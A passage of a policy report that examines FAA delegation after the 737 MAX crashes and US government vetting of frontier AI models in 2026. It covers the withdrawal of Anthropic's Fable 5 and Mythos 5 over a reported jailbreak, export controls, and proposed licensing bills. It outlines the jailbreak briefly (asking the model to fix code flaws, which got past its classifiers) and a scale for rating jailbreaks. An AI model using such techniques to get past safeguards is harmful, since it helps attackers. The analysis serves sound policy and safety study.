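The MAX crashes don't show that the FAA should do all the checking itself. The agency's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that this would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Even with the money, the FAA could hardly know a Boeing aircraft as well as Boeing does, because people gain that knowledge by designing it. Deaths on American airlines fell to almost none in the decade after 2009, while delegation was growing. European regulators relied heavily on the FAA's work when they approved the MAX, and they missed the problem too.

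Delegation works well when an engineer checks something familiar against a published standard, such as whether a seat survives a given load. The FAA can repeat a sample of those checks, and errors are easy to prove. Assessing MCAS, by contrast, required judging how a surprised crew would behave, and Boeing stood to lose money if the answer was unfavourable. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure.

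Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The main changes were these:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and about later changes to them.
- The FAA has to check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on critical new design features.
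- The FAA approves the individual employees who act for it and assigns them advisers from its own staff.
- Managers who interfere with those employees break the law.

These rules address the failure well, but they cover design and not manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with the company and FAA inspectors alternating weeks.

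### Which lessons need many cases or settled tests

The deadline studies were possible only because the FDA decides so many cases. If the true rates of severe problems in two groups of drugs are 5% and 15%, a study needs about 140 drugs in each group, or 280 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The HFEA, with at most three new research projects a year, would take more than 90 years to decide that many cases. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also decides too few cases for such a study, and Trump's 2025 order penalises its late reviews more directly than the drug fee law penalises the FDA's. A body with so few cases has to rely on the evidence on drugs to decide how much to worry about deadlines. A simple precaution is to let reviewers extend a deadline without financial penalty if they give a written reason.

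Settled tests matter at least as much. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulators know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and have standard ways to measure it in large trials. The FDA can also see that a trial is taking place, and the company sells the same molecule that it tested. Approval becomes less reliable if any of these conditions is missing. Experts did not agree on what aducanumab's effect on amyloid meant for patients, which left room for a decision based on enthusiasm. Key FAA engineers assessed a version of the MAX's MCAS that Boeing had already replaced.

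The lessons about delegation and access apply however few cases a regulator handles. Even with one case a year, it can require applicants to report every significant change, keep a record of each contact with them, and write its own briefing for outside advisers. It can also run its own test of the assumption that the applicant's safety case depends on most. For Boeing, that would have meant putting ordinary airline pilots in a simulator.

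## The American government's vetting of AI models in 2026

Congress gave the FDA and the FAA the power to keep a product off the market. It has passed no such law for AI models, but in June 2026 the American government forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to delay a wide release. These decisions concerned the release of finished models, and nobody needed permission to train one.

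### From Mythos to the June order

In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It could help attackers break into computers or help defenders find the flaws first, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. During the spring the White House resisted Anthropic's plans to widen access, although no published rule gave it authority over the decision.

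Senior figures disagreed about how dangerous Mythos was. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, worried that attacks using it could harm the financial system. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI chief, suggested that Anthropic had raised too many false alarms about safety. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, recounts in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that a few weeks later Sacks put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a similar level to Mythos and praised OpenAI for making it widely available.

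Some officials had publicly compared their planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. President Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The signed version gave the government 30 days to review a model before release, down from 90. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports that this cut helped persuade Trump to sign.

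Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and it appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 told several agencies to build a review system within 60 days:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability.
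- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
- The government helps the developer choose those partners.

The threshold depends on what a model can do, not on how much computation went into it, so nobody can apply it until a training run has produced something to test. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer who thinks the NSA has misclassified its model therefore has no appeal under the order, though this hardly matters if taking part is really voluntary.

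### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two models on 9 June, when the agencies still had more than seven weeks to finish the review system. Fable 5 went to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected.

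Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They referred him to Bessent, and the two spoke the same day, Fortune (2026) reported.

The next day officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat". At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The company faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary,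 according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody that night. By contrast, a British fertility clinic can appeal against a new licence condition before it takes effect.

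### The security case and Anthropic's reply

Sacks, who was no longer the government's AI chief, gave the fullest public version of its case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. He said that a partner both sides trusted had shown that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable, that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. In his account, the government imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident and could have avoided the ban by pausing access.

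Officials may also have worried about unauthorised Chinese access, which *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists among the reported reasons. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), officials were concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. That would be a reason to restrict Mythos but not to withdraw Fable. Since Lutnick gave no reasons, outsiders couldn't tell which concern had led to which restriction.

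Anthropic replied that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. By the time the ban ended, the company's tests had shown that several weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to what the report contained.

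These tests show that the output in Amazon's report was not especially dangerous, but they don't rule out the same technique producing something worse. An official could reasonably fear that a trick that got past Fable's filters for a minor flaw would also work for a serious one, since Fable had the full ability of Mythos behind its filters. Anthropic replied that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so a user can get through the outer layer without reaching anything dangerous. It also said that in thousands of hours of testing, nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

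Testers could have settled much of this by trying Amazon's technique on harder targets. Government testers got involved after the shutdown, but their reported conclusions seem to conflict. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, found Anthropic's first fixes inadequate, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic, however, reports that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true if the safeguards were strong in general but weak against this technique. The public can't check, because officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the agencies carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

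Another difficulty was that nobody had an agreed scale for how bad a jailbreak is. Lutnick had nothing like the FAA's failure categories to work from. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

1. how far it takes the user beyond what other tools can already do
2. how many different kinds of attack it works for
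3. how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
4. how easily somebody could find out about it

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two points, but probably not on the third, since it sounds simple to use. The scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about. But it also has companies writing the test that the government might use to judge them.

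### A doubtful use of export law

Lutnick relied on export controls, which Congress created to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries. The rules let the Commerce Department confidentially tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction, with immediate effect. Rozenshtein, a law professor, wrote that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

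An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, identifies two weaknesses. The regulation that Lutnick cited covers military intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, but his letter covered the citizens of every foreign country. It is also doubtful that using a model online counts as an export. Under the rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can be a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the technology is released. Fable users see the model's answers but not its parameters.

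The government could argue that providing a model's answers to a foreign developer is a deemed export, because the developer can collect millions of them and use them to train a rival model. The essay counters that the rules don't treat releasing a finished program to a foreigner as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the original code. Rozenshtein mentions another theory, under which some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they help somebody build cyberweapons. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it. He found the legal authority plausible, while the Harvard essay called it "novel and uncertain".

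A company has few ways to challenge an export control. Appeals generally go to an official in the same department, and the 2018 export control statute exempts these decisions from the law courts normally use to review federal agencies. Courts can still hear claims that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

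An earlier essay in Just Security had predicted that courts would quickly block any permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute. The essay overestimated how much a company gains from winning in court after its main product has been off the market for months. Anthropic complied and negotiated. On 18 June, a group of House members wrote to the Commerce Department with questions about what they called a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

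### The negotiated release

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions on an approved list. He wrote that suitable safeguards were in place, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious use and work with the government on procedures for future releases. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had been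 ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He didn't define "alignment", which is a much broader aim than fixing one jailbreak.

Anthropic also promised the government early access to major new models, dedicated staff and a large allocation of computing power for testing and research. The government needs all three to test models properly. But testers who depend on a company's engineers and chips are in a weak position to criticise it, much like an FDA reviewer whose briefing document the applicant helped to write.

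The withdrawal did some damage. Allied governments were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, and they lost access without warning. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic says, the withdrawal was a wrongful refusal that made some computer systems less safe for at least 18 days.

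OpenAI had planned a wide release of its next model, GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it launched the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Ten days later, Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported that officials were dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

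OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but the government had just shut down a competitor's best products in an afternoon. "This is a de-facto licensing regime," one person told Axios the day after the shutdown, adding that companies would now be afraid to defy the White House. Ball had predicted as much when Trump signed the order, and repeated the argument on 26 June in Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Both are right about the largest developers, at least in practice, if the test of licensing is whether an official can refuse permission before the activity starts. Smaller developers with weaker models still didn't need anyone's approval.

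### A framework that only some companies have read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework at about the start of August, roughly on time. On 4 August White House staff went through it with invited companies, including Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not intend to publish it. The order required secrecy only for the tests of hacking ability. There are good reasons to keep those tests secret, since attackers could learn from them what to look for and developers could train models to pass them. Those reasons don't seem to apply to the rules on deadlines, confidentiality and who qualifies as a trusted partner.

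Smaller companies and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download, mostly had to guess what the reviewers wanted, and a company can't design a model to pass a review without knowing that. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argued that keeping the rules secret favours the big companies that have read them. Nolan (2026) reported the same complaint from critics in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

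On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter, signed by more than two dozen groups from the left and the right, asking Trump to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The legal group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, almost all blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that the public did not know which models the framework covered or whether companies were allowed to share them with foreign governments.

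| Decision | Who made it | Power used | Evidence and reasons made public | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown, 12 June | Commerce secretary, after White House and Treasury talks | Export controls | None in the letter | Mostly within the Commerce Department |
| Mythos 5 for listed institutions, 26 June | Commerce secretary | Export controls | "Significant progress"; no test results | Same, and the list can change at any time |
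| End of controls, 30 June | Commerce secretary, after agency heads agreed | Export controls | Anthropic's promises; no test results | Not needed by Anthropic |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6, 26 June to 8 July | Officials not publicly identified | A request | None | Nothing formal to appeal against |
| Framework, August | Treasury, NSA and other agencies | Executive order | Text unpublished | The order creates no enforceable right |

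### Hurried officials and an old quarrel

Ball's criticism carries some weight because he worked for this administration and says he is inclined to sympathise with it. He thinks politicians are reasonably good at deciding what is fair, such as whether a company may secretly give some users worse answers, but bad at technical judgments that depend on a lot of detail, such as what a jailbreak makes possible and how it compares with others. He argues that officials made a judgment of the second kind in June with little time, little technical background and "a set of political prejudices about the company".

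The Defense Department had been trying since February to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute, and the two sides were still in court. Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, publicly celebrated the export control. Another official said "They screwed us" in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), where officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June order. That complaint is odd because the order was voluntary and the review system it called for did not exist yet.

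Some evidence counts against the theory that the government acted mainly out of spite. Two weeks later it restricted GPT-5.6, although it had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI. An official told Axios that other existing models fell short of Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. The Commerce Department also brought in CAISI and the NSA, so Ball's description fits the events of 12 June better than the weeks that followed. The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes and made a quiet request to OpenAI, but Anthropic had already released its model, so there was less time for a gentler approach. The quarrel probably affected how harshly the government acted more than whether it acted.

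Ball also thinks Anthropic was naive to release Fable without explicit approval while it had several disputes with the administration, whatever the order said. That may be good advice for a company, but it means that an applicant's safety depends partly on staying friendly with the government, which is a serious flaw in a regulatory system.

He compares the vetting with the FDA's drug approval process. The law lists the grounds on which the FDA can refuse a drug, and the agency has to explain a refusal in writing. The company can appeal within the agency and then in court. Political pressure still reaches the FDA, as the voucher programme showed, but career reviewers and a written record are obstacles to it.

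### Calls, lobbying and election money

At least six companies contacted senior officials in the day before the shutdown. Amazon was one, and Axios did not name the others. If they were competitors, they stood to gain from the withdrawal of the most capable model on the market, but they could equally have been customers who feared an attack.

Self-interest alone does not easily explain Amazon's motives. It had invested roughly $13 billion in Anthropic, according to the Miami Herald, and it supplies Anthropic with computing power, so it had a lot to lose. It also develops its own models. Jassy reportedly told Bessent he was worried about all of the leading models, not only Anthropic's. A regulator should want companies to report dangers, including those in a competitor's product. It should also record who called, what they said and what they stood to gain. The public has no such record for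 11 and 12 June.

Three weeks earlier, technology leaders had pushed in the opposite direction, when their calls delayed Trump's order and the review period shrank. By phoning people they knew, companies had therefore helped both to weaken the general rule and to bring about a drastic decision in a single case.

The AI companies also spend money on influence, though the amounts are small beside their revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from $1.76 million and $720,000 in 2024. Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying for all its interests. Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Meta set aside about $65 million for state races. In February 2026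 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards. None of this money visibly protected Anthropic in June, and it may have made things worse by marking the company as an opponent.

People also move between government and the AI industry. Sacks came from venture capital and reportedly lobbied the president about the order after leaving his White House post. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, worked for the AI data company Scale AI between two periods in government. His name is one of the few things left visible in the records Protect Democracy obtained. Anthropic has recruited Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who also worked in the Obama White House, to run its global affairs. Such moves are hard to avoid while most of the expertise is in the industry.

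The most direct research on capture in this field predates these events. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry gains influence and what capture would look like. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers pay attention to, came up in 15 of the interviews, advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9.

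These numbers show what 17 experts worried about, not how often any of the methods worked, and a different group might have given different answers. Still, control of information describes June 2026 well, because the main evidence about the jailbreak came from Amazon and Anthropic, which both had a financial interest in the outcome. The study recommended more technical expertise in government and more transparency, and the order to CAISI to stop publishing went against that advice. But the interviews were about companies' influence over the government, and in June the government exerted at least as much influence over a company.

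### An argument against licensing, or for a proper law

Opponents of licensing can cite the affair as a warning. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that any regulatory choke point will become "a tool of political power", however good its designers' intentions. It preferred that companies voluntarily share new models with CAISI for a few weeks before release, which would need no new law.

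After June, the first half of that argument looks stronger but the second looks weaker, because the choke point appeared under a voluntary programme, in a country with no AI licensing law, ten days after the president had denied any intention of creating one. Export controls were enough to create the choke point, and every future president will have them too, so declining to pass a licensing law doesn't keep politicians out of these decisions. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after the fact.

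The lack of a statute had one advantage. The government was on doubtful legal ground, so it had a reason to settle quickly. An official with a clear statutory power to refuse a release could have kept Fable off the market for longer, with less risk of losing in court. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president would probably also control that official. A badly written law could therefore make matters worse.

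Anthropic, Ball, Rozenshtein and the Center for American Progress agree about little else, but all want Congress to set out a process for the government to follow. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, would allow temporary restrictions on a model but insist on disclosure and access to the courts, and it regards some pending bills as a start. Two days before the shutdown, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block unsafe models, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic could afford to comply with such a law more easily than a small competitor could, so it has a commercial interest in supporting one.

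Suppose the law had let Lutnick suspend a model for 14 days but required him to give Anthropic his evidence within 48 hours. The ban would then have lapsed unless testers showed that the jailbreak unlocked abilities that weaker models lacked. Lutnick could still have acted on 12 June, as he should be able to if a threat is urgent. But Anthropic could have answered the actual evidence by the following Monday, and its comparison with other models would have been directly relevant to the legal test. CAISI and the NSA would have had to say in writing what was wrong with the first fix. Officials who disliked the company would have had to persuade the testers, and perhaps a judge, before they could extend the ban.

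## Proposals to license AI training runs

A 14-day limit on suspensions would have helped in the Fable dispute, but only after Anthropic had built the model. Since 2023 some people in and around the AI industry have wanted the government to decide before training starts. In May of that year Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licences. That summer Anderljung and colleagues suggested that licensing might have to cover a model's development as well as its deployment. Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, argued for government authorisation before training.

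One reason to decide on a license before training begins is that refusing a finished model wastes the money spent training it. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. A company that has spent that much will fight a refusal, and the official deciding the case will know this. Refusing a plan wastes much less money, but the official then has no model to test.

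### A design based on aircraft certification

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a full licensing process, modelled mainly on the way the FAA certifies a type of aircraft. It would apply to any model whose planned training computation exceeds a large threshold:

1. The company consults the regulator while the model is still an idea.
2. Before training, the company needs a "training authorization". This specifies the model, the timetable, how the company expects the model's abilities to grow during the run, and the safety and security measures that the two sides have agreed and the regulator has verified.
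3. The regulator monitors the run. Meanwhile it writes a list of requirements for release, and the company plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
4. After training, the company carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
5. If the model passes, the regulator issues a "deployment card" with the conditions of legal use, and instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

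The forecast in the training authorization is probably the best idea in the design. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, and the regulator could compare each copy's abilities with the forecast. If a model were far ahead of its forecast, the regulator would have good reason to pause the run, even if nobody had yet found anything dangerous in the model.

The timing of the release requirements is less convincing. The regulator would write them with the company's help while the company was spending its $140 million, so the regulator would be under pressure to require only what this model could pass. The FDA faced a similar problem when it wrote a briefing document with Biogen. *Certified Safe* also supports copying the FAA partly by citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, but that count excludes the 346 people who died in the two 737 MAX crashes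 abroad.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges several weaknesses in its proposal. A company could secretly use a model internally before the regulator had approved it. A compute threshold may be a poor way to separate dangerous models from safe ones, and the approval process could slow American innovation. Most seriously, nobody has a list of specific requirements that would guarantee a model is ready for release, or reliable experiments to test them, so the regulator would have very little on which to base a decision.

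This is a reason to build up to licensing gradually. Haydn Belfield, a British researcher on AI policy, has proposed a phased route that starts with companies notifying the government of large runs and ends with pre-approval. Notification would take little effort, and officials would learn how many runs to expect, how accurately companies predict the computation they will use, and how often a model turns out more capable than its developer forecast. The last phase might never arrive, because companies would have years to lobby against it. A statute could reduce that risk by setting the date of each phase in advance, so that stopping one would require a vote of Congress.

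### Five American plans

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Seven weeks later they introduced its core as a much shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, H.R. 10538 in the House, goes much further and proposes an outright ban. At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined principles for a law. The Trump administration has also considered an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

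| Plan | What triggers action | Who decides | Could it stop training? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Being a large frontier developer | CAISI, relying on private verifiers | No | No blocking power to appeal against |
| FRONTIER Act | An "imminent catastrophic risk" from a model above 10^26 operations | Commerce secretary | Yes, in an emergency | Hearing in the department, then federal court |
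| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Any advanced AI development during a pause, then "superintelligence" | New cabinet-level agency | Yes | Not in the sponsors' summary |
| Amodei's principles | Unacceptable risk to the public | The government | Yes | A "well-defined administrative process" |
| FINRA-style regulator | Unsettled | Industry-funded body under a federal agency | Unsettled | Unsettled |

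An older Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would apply only when an AI system is released. Under the text on Congress.wiki, nobody could deploy an advanced AI system unless its developer had met certain requirements, such as giving the Energy Department details of the system's training on request. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

None of the bills would itself set up a permanent system like the HFEA's, with a decision on each project before it starts, although the agency in the Sanders and Casar plan might create one. The FRONTIER Act comes closest among the bipartisan plans, but it would let the government stop training runs rather than require approval before they start. This difference matters most when nobody can tell whether a run is safe. A licensing system would keep that run from starting until the developer made the case for it, whereas the FRONTIER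 Act would let it continue unless the government made the case for stopping it.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency power

Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on it and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. "Large" developers, which have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, would also have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a licensed private verifier. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, auditors would check whether a large developer follows its own framework, but only very large developers would be judged on whether their safety practices are good enough.

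The bill would bar a large developer from developing a frontier model without a current registration, but it gives officials no grounds for refusing a company that fills in the form and pays the fee. In effect, this is the notification phase of Belfield's route rather than a licence. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is trivial for a company with a billion-dollar research budget.

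The emergency power is much stronger. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use in these steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination that there is an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.
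2. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
3. A provisional order takes effect for up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary has to hand over the information behind the order and prove that the evidence is adequate.
4. With a full written finding, the secretary can issue a final order for 90 days and renew it as often as new findings justify. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

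Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and an individual who did so wilfully could be imprisoned for up to ten years. An order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so that developers could not evade it by training a replacement that way.

Anthropic would have been better off under these rules in June than under export controls, because it would have received a stated basis for the order, the evidence and a hearing. But no court could review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the secretary had issued a final one. The restrictions on Fable lasted 18 days, so a secretary could repeat them without any judge examining the evidence. The secretary would have to send Congress a copy of the order within three days but would not have to publish it.

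The bill has other gaps. The secretary must prepare a technical assessment before issuing a final order only "if the Secretary has published methods" for judging the risk, so a secretary who has published none can skip the assessment. Under another clause, federal officials, including the president, can restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency power. That limit is valuable, but an official could try to avoid it by citing another ground, such as Chinese access, or by giving none, as Lutnick did in June.

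The compute threshold is another problem. The department could raise it above 10^26 operations but not lower it, and Anthropic says that most of its frontier models have not exceeded that amount. For a model below the threshold, the secretary could not use the emergency power and the clause restraining the president would not apply, so officials would again have to rely on export controls.

The bill also contains a clause that would limit state regulation. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at the existing safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Its wording is broader and would apparently stop a state from requiring a developer to obtain outside approval before training. Congress would then have barred the states from licensing training runs but would not have required a license itself.

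The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is unlikely to pass in this Congress. It is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Like Rand Paul's bill on pathogen research, the FRONTIER Act will expire on 3 January 2027 if it has not been enacted.

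### Private verifiers

Obernolte and Trahan want private companies to do most of the checking. The argument is that a private verifier can pay enough to attract machine learning engineers, can grow faster than a government office, and can lose its licence if it does bad work. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would have access to a very large developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. It would also check models that the developer uses only internally. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

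The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. British animal experiments face a similar harm-benefit test, but there an official does the weighing. Under this bill, a private company hired by the developer would weigh a small chance of mass death against benefits such as faster drug discovery.

Discussing Illinois's audit law in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) points out that auditors who depend on AI companies for their fees will tend to compete to be the least demanding. Bullock thinks federal rules on conflicts of interest and licensing could prevent this. They might, but the market would be tiny. Probably only about five companies would meet the test for a very large developer, so a verifier that lost one client for being too strict would lose about a fifth of its possible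 customers. It would be better for the government to assign verifiers and collect the fees.

The bill also protects the verifier from claims over a catastrophe unless people who were seriously injured, or the families of those injured or killed, can prove wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, since few companies would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the main penalty for carelessness would then be losing the licence, and the department would have to notice the carelessness first.

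Bullock criticised the June draft for leaving it unclear what would happen if a company ignored its auditor. The FRONTIER Act only partly fixes this. A developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about each recommendation, and the verifier then gives an opinion on the response. The listed penalties cover failing to respond but not failing to act. Regulations might add such a penalty, but under the Act as written, a developer could respond that it intends to do nothing, and only an emergency order could compel it to act.

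Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework yet, mainly because it would build expertise inside the government, with $100 million a year for CAISI. He still thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. A few members of both parties backed the draft, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act blocks a narrower set of state laws but drops the money for CAISI.

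### A regulator modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. In July 2026 the US Treasury under Scott Bessent helped draft a plan for a similar body for AI, which the industry would pay for and the SEC would oversee. According to Yang's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, which relays a Bloomberg report, technology and financial companies would help set the standards. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was considering the proposal.

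Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a similar idea that week. A board of independent technical experts would review models under federal oversight, and the industry would supply the money and computing power. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised it. Such ready agreement among rivals on their own regulator raises the question of whether they expect it to be strict, though they may have wanted only something more predictable than the previous month's restrictions.

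A FINRA-style body could hire quickly and pay well, and the president would not appoint its staff. But creating one would not get around the Supreme Court's ruling on removal power. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably can't make the final decision on who may stay in business. A FINRA-style AI regulator that blocked a training run would face the same objection, so the final decision would belong to the SEC, whose members the president can almost certainly now dismiss.

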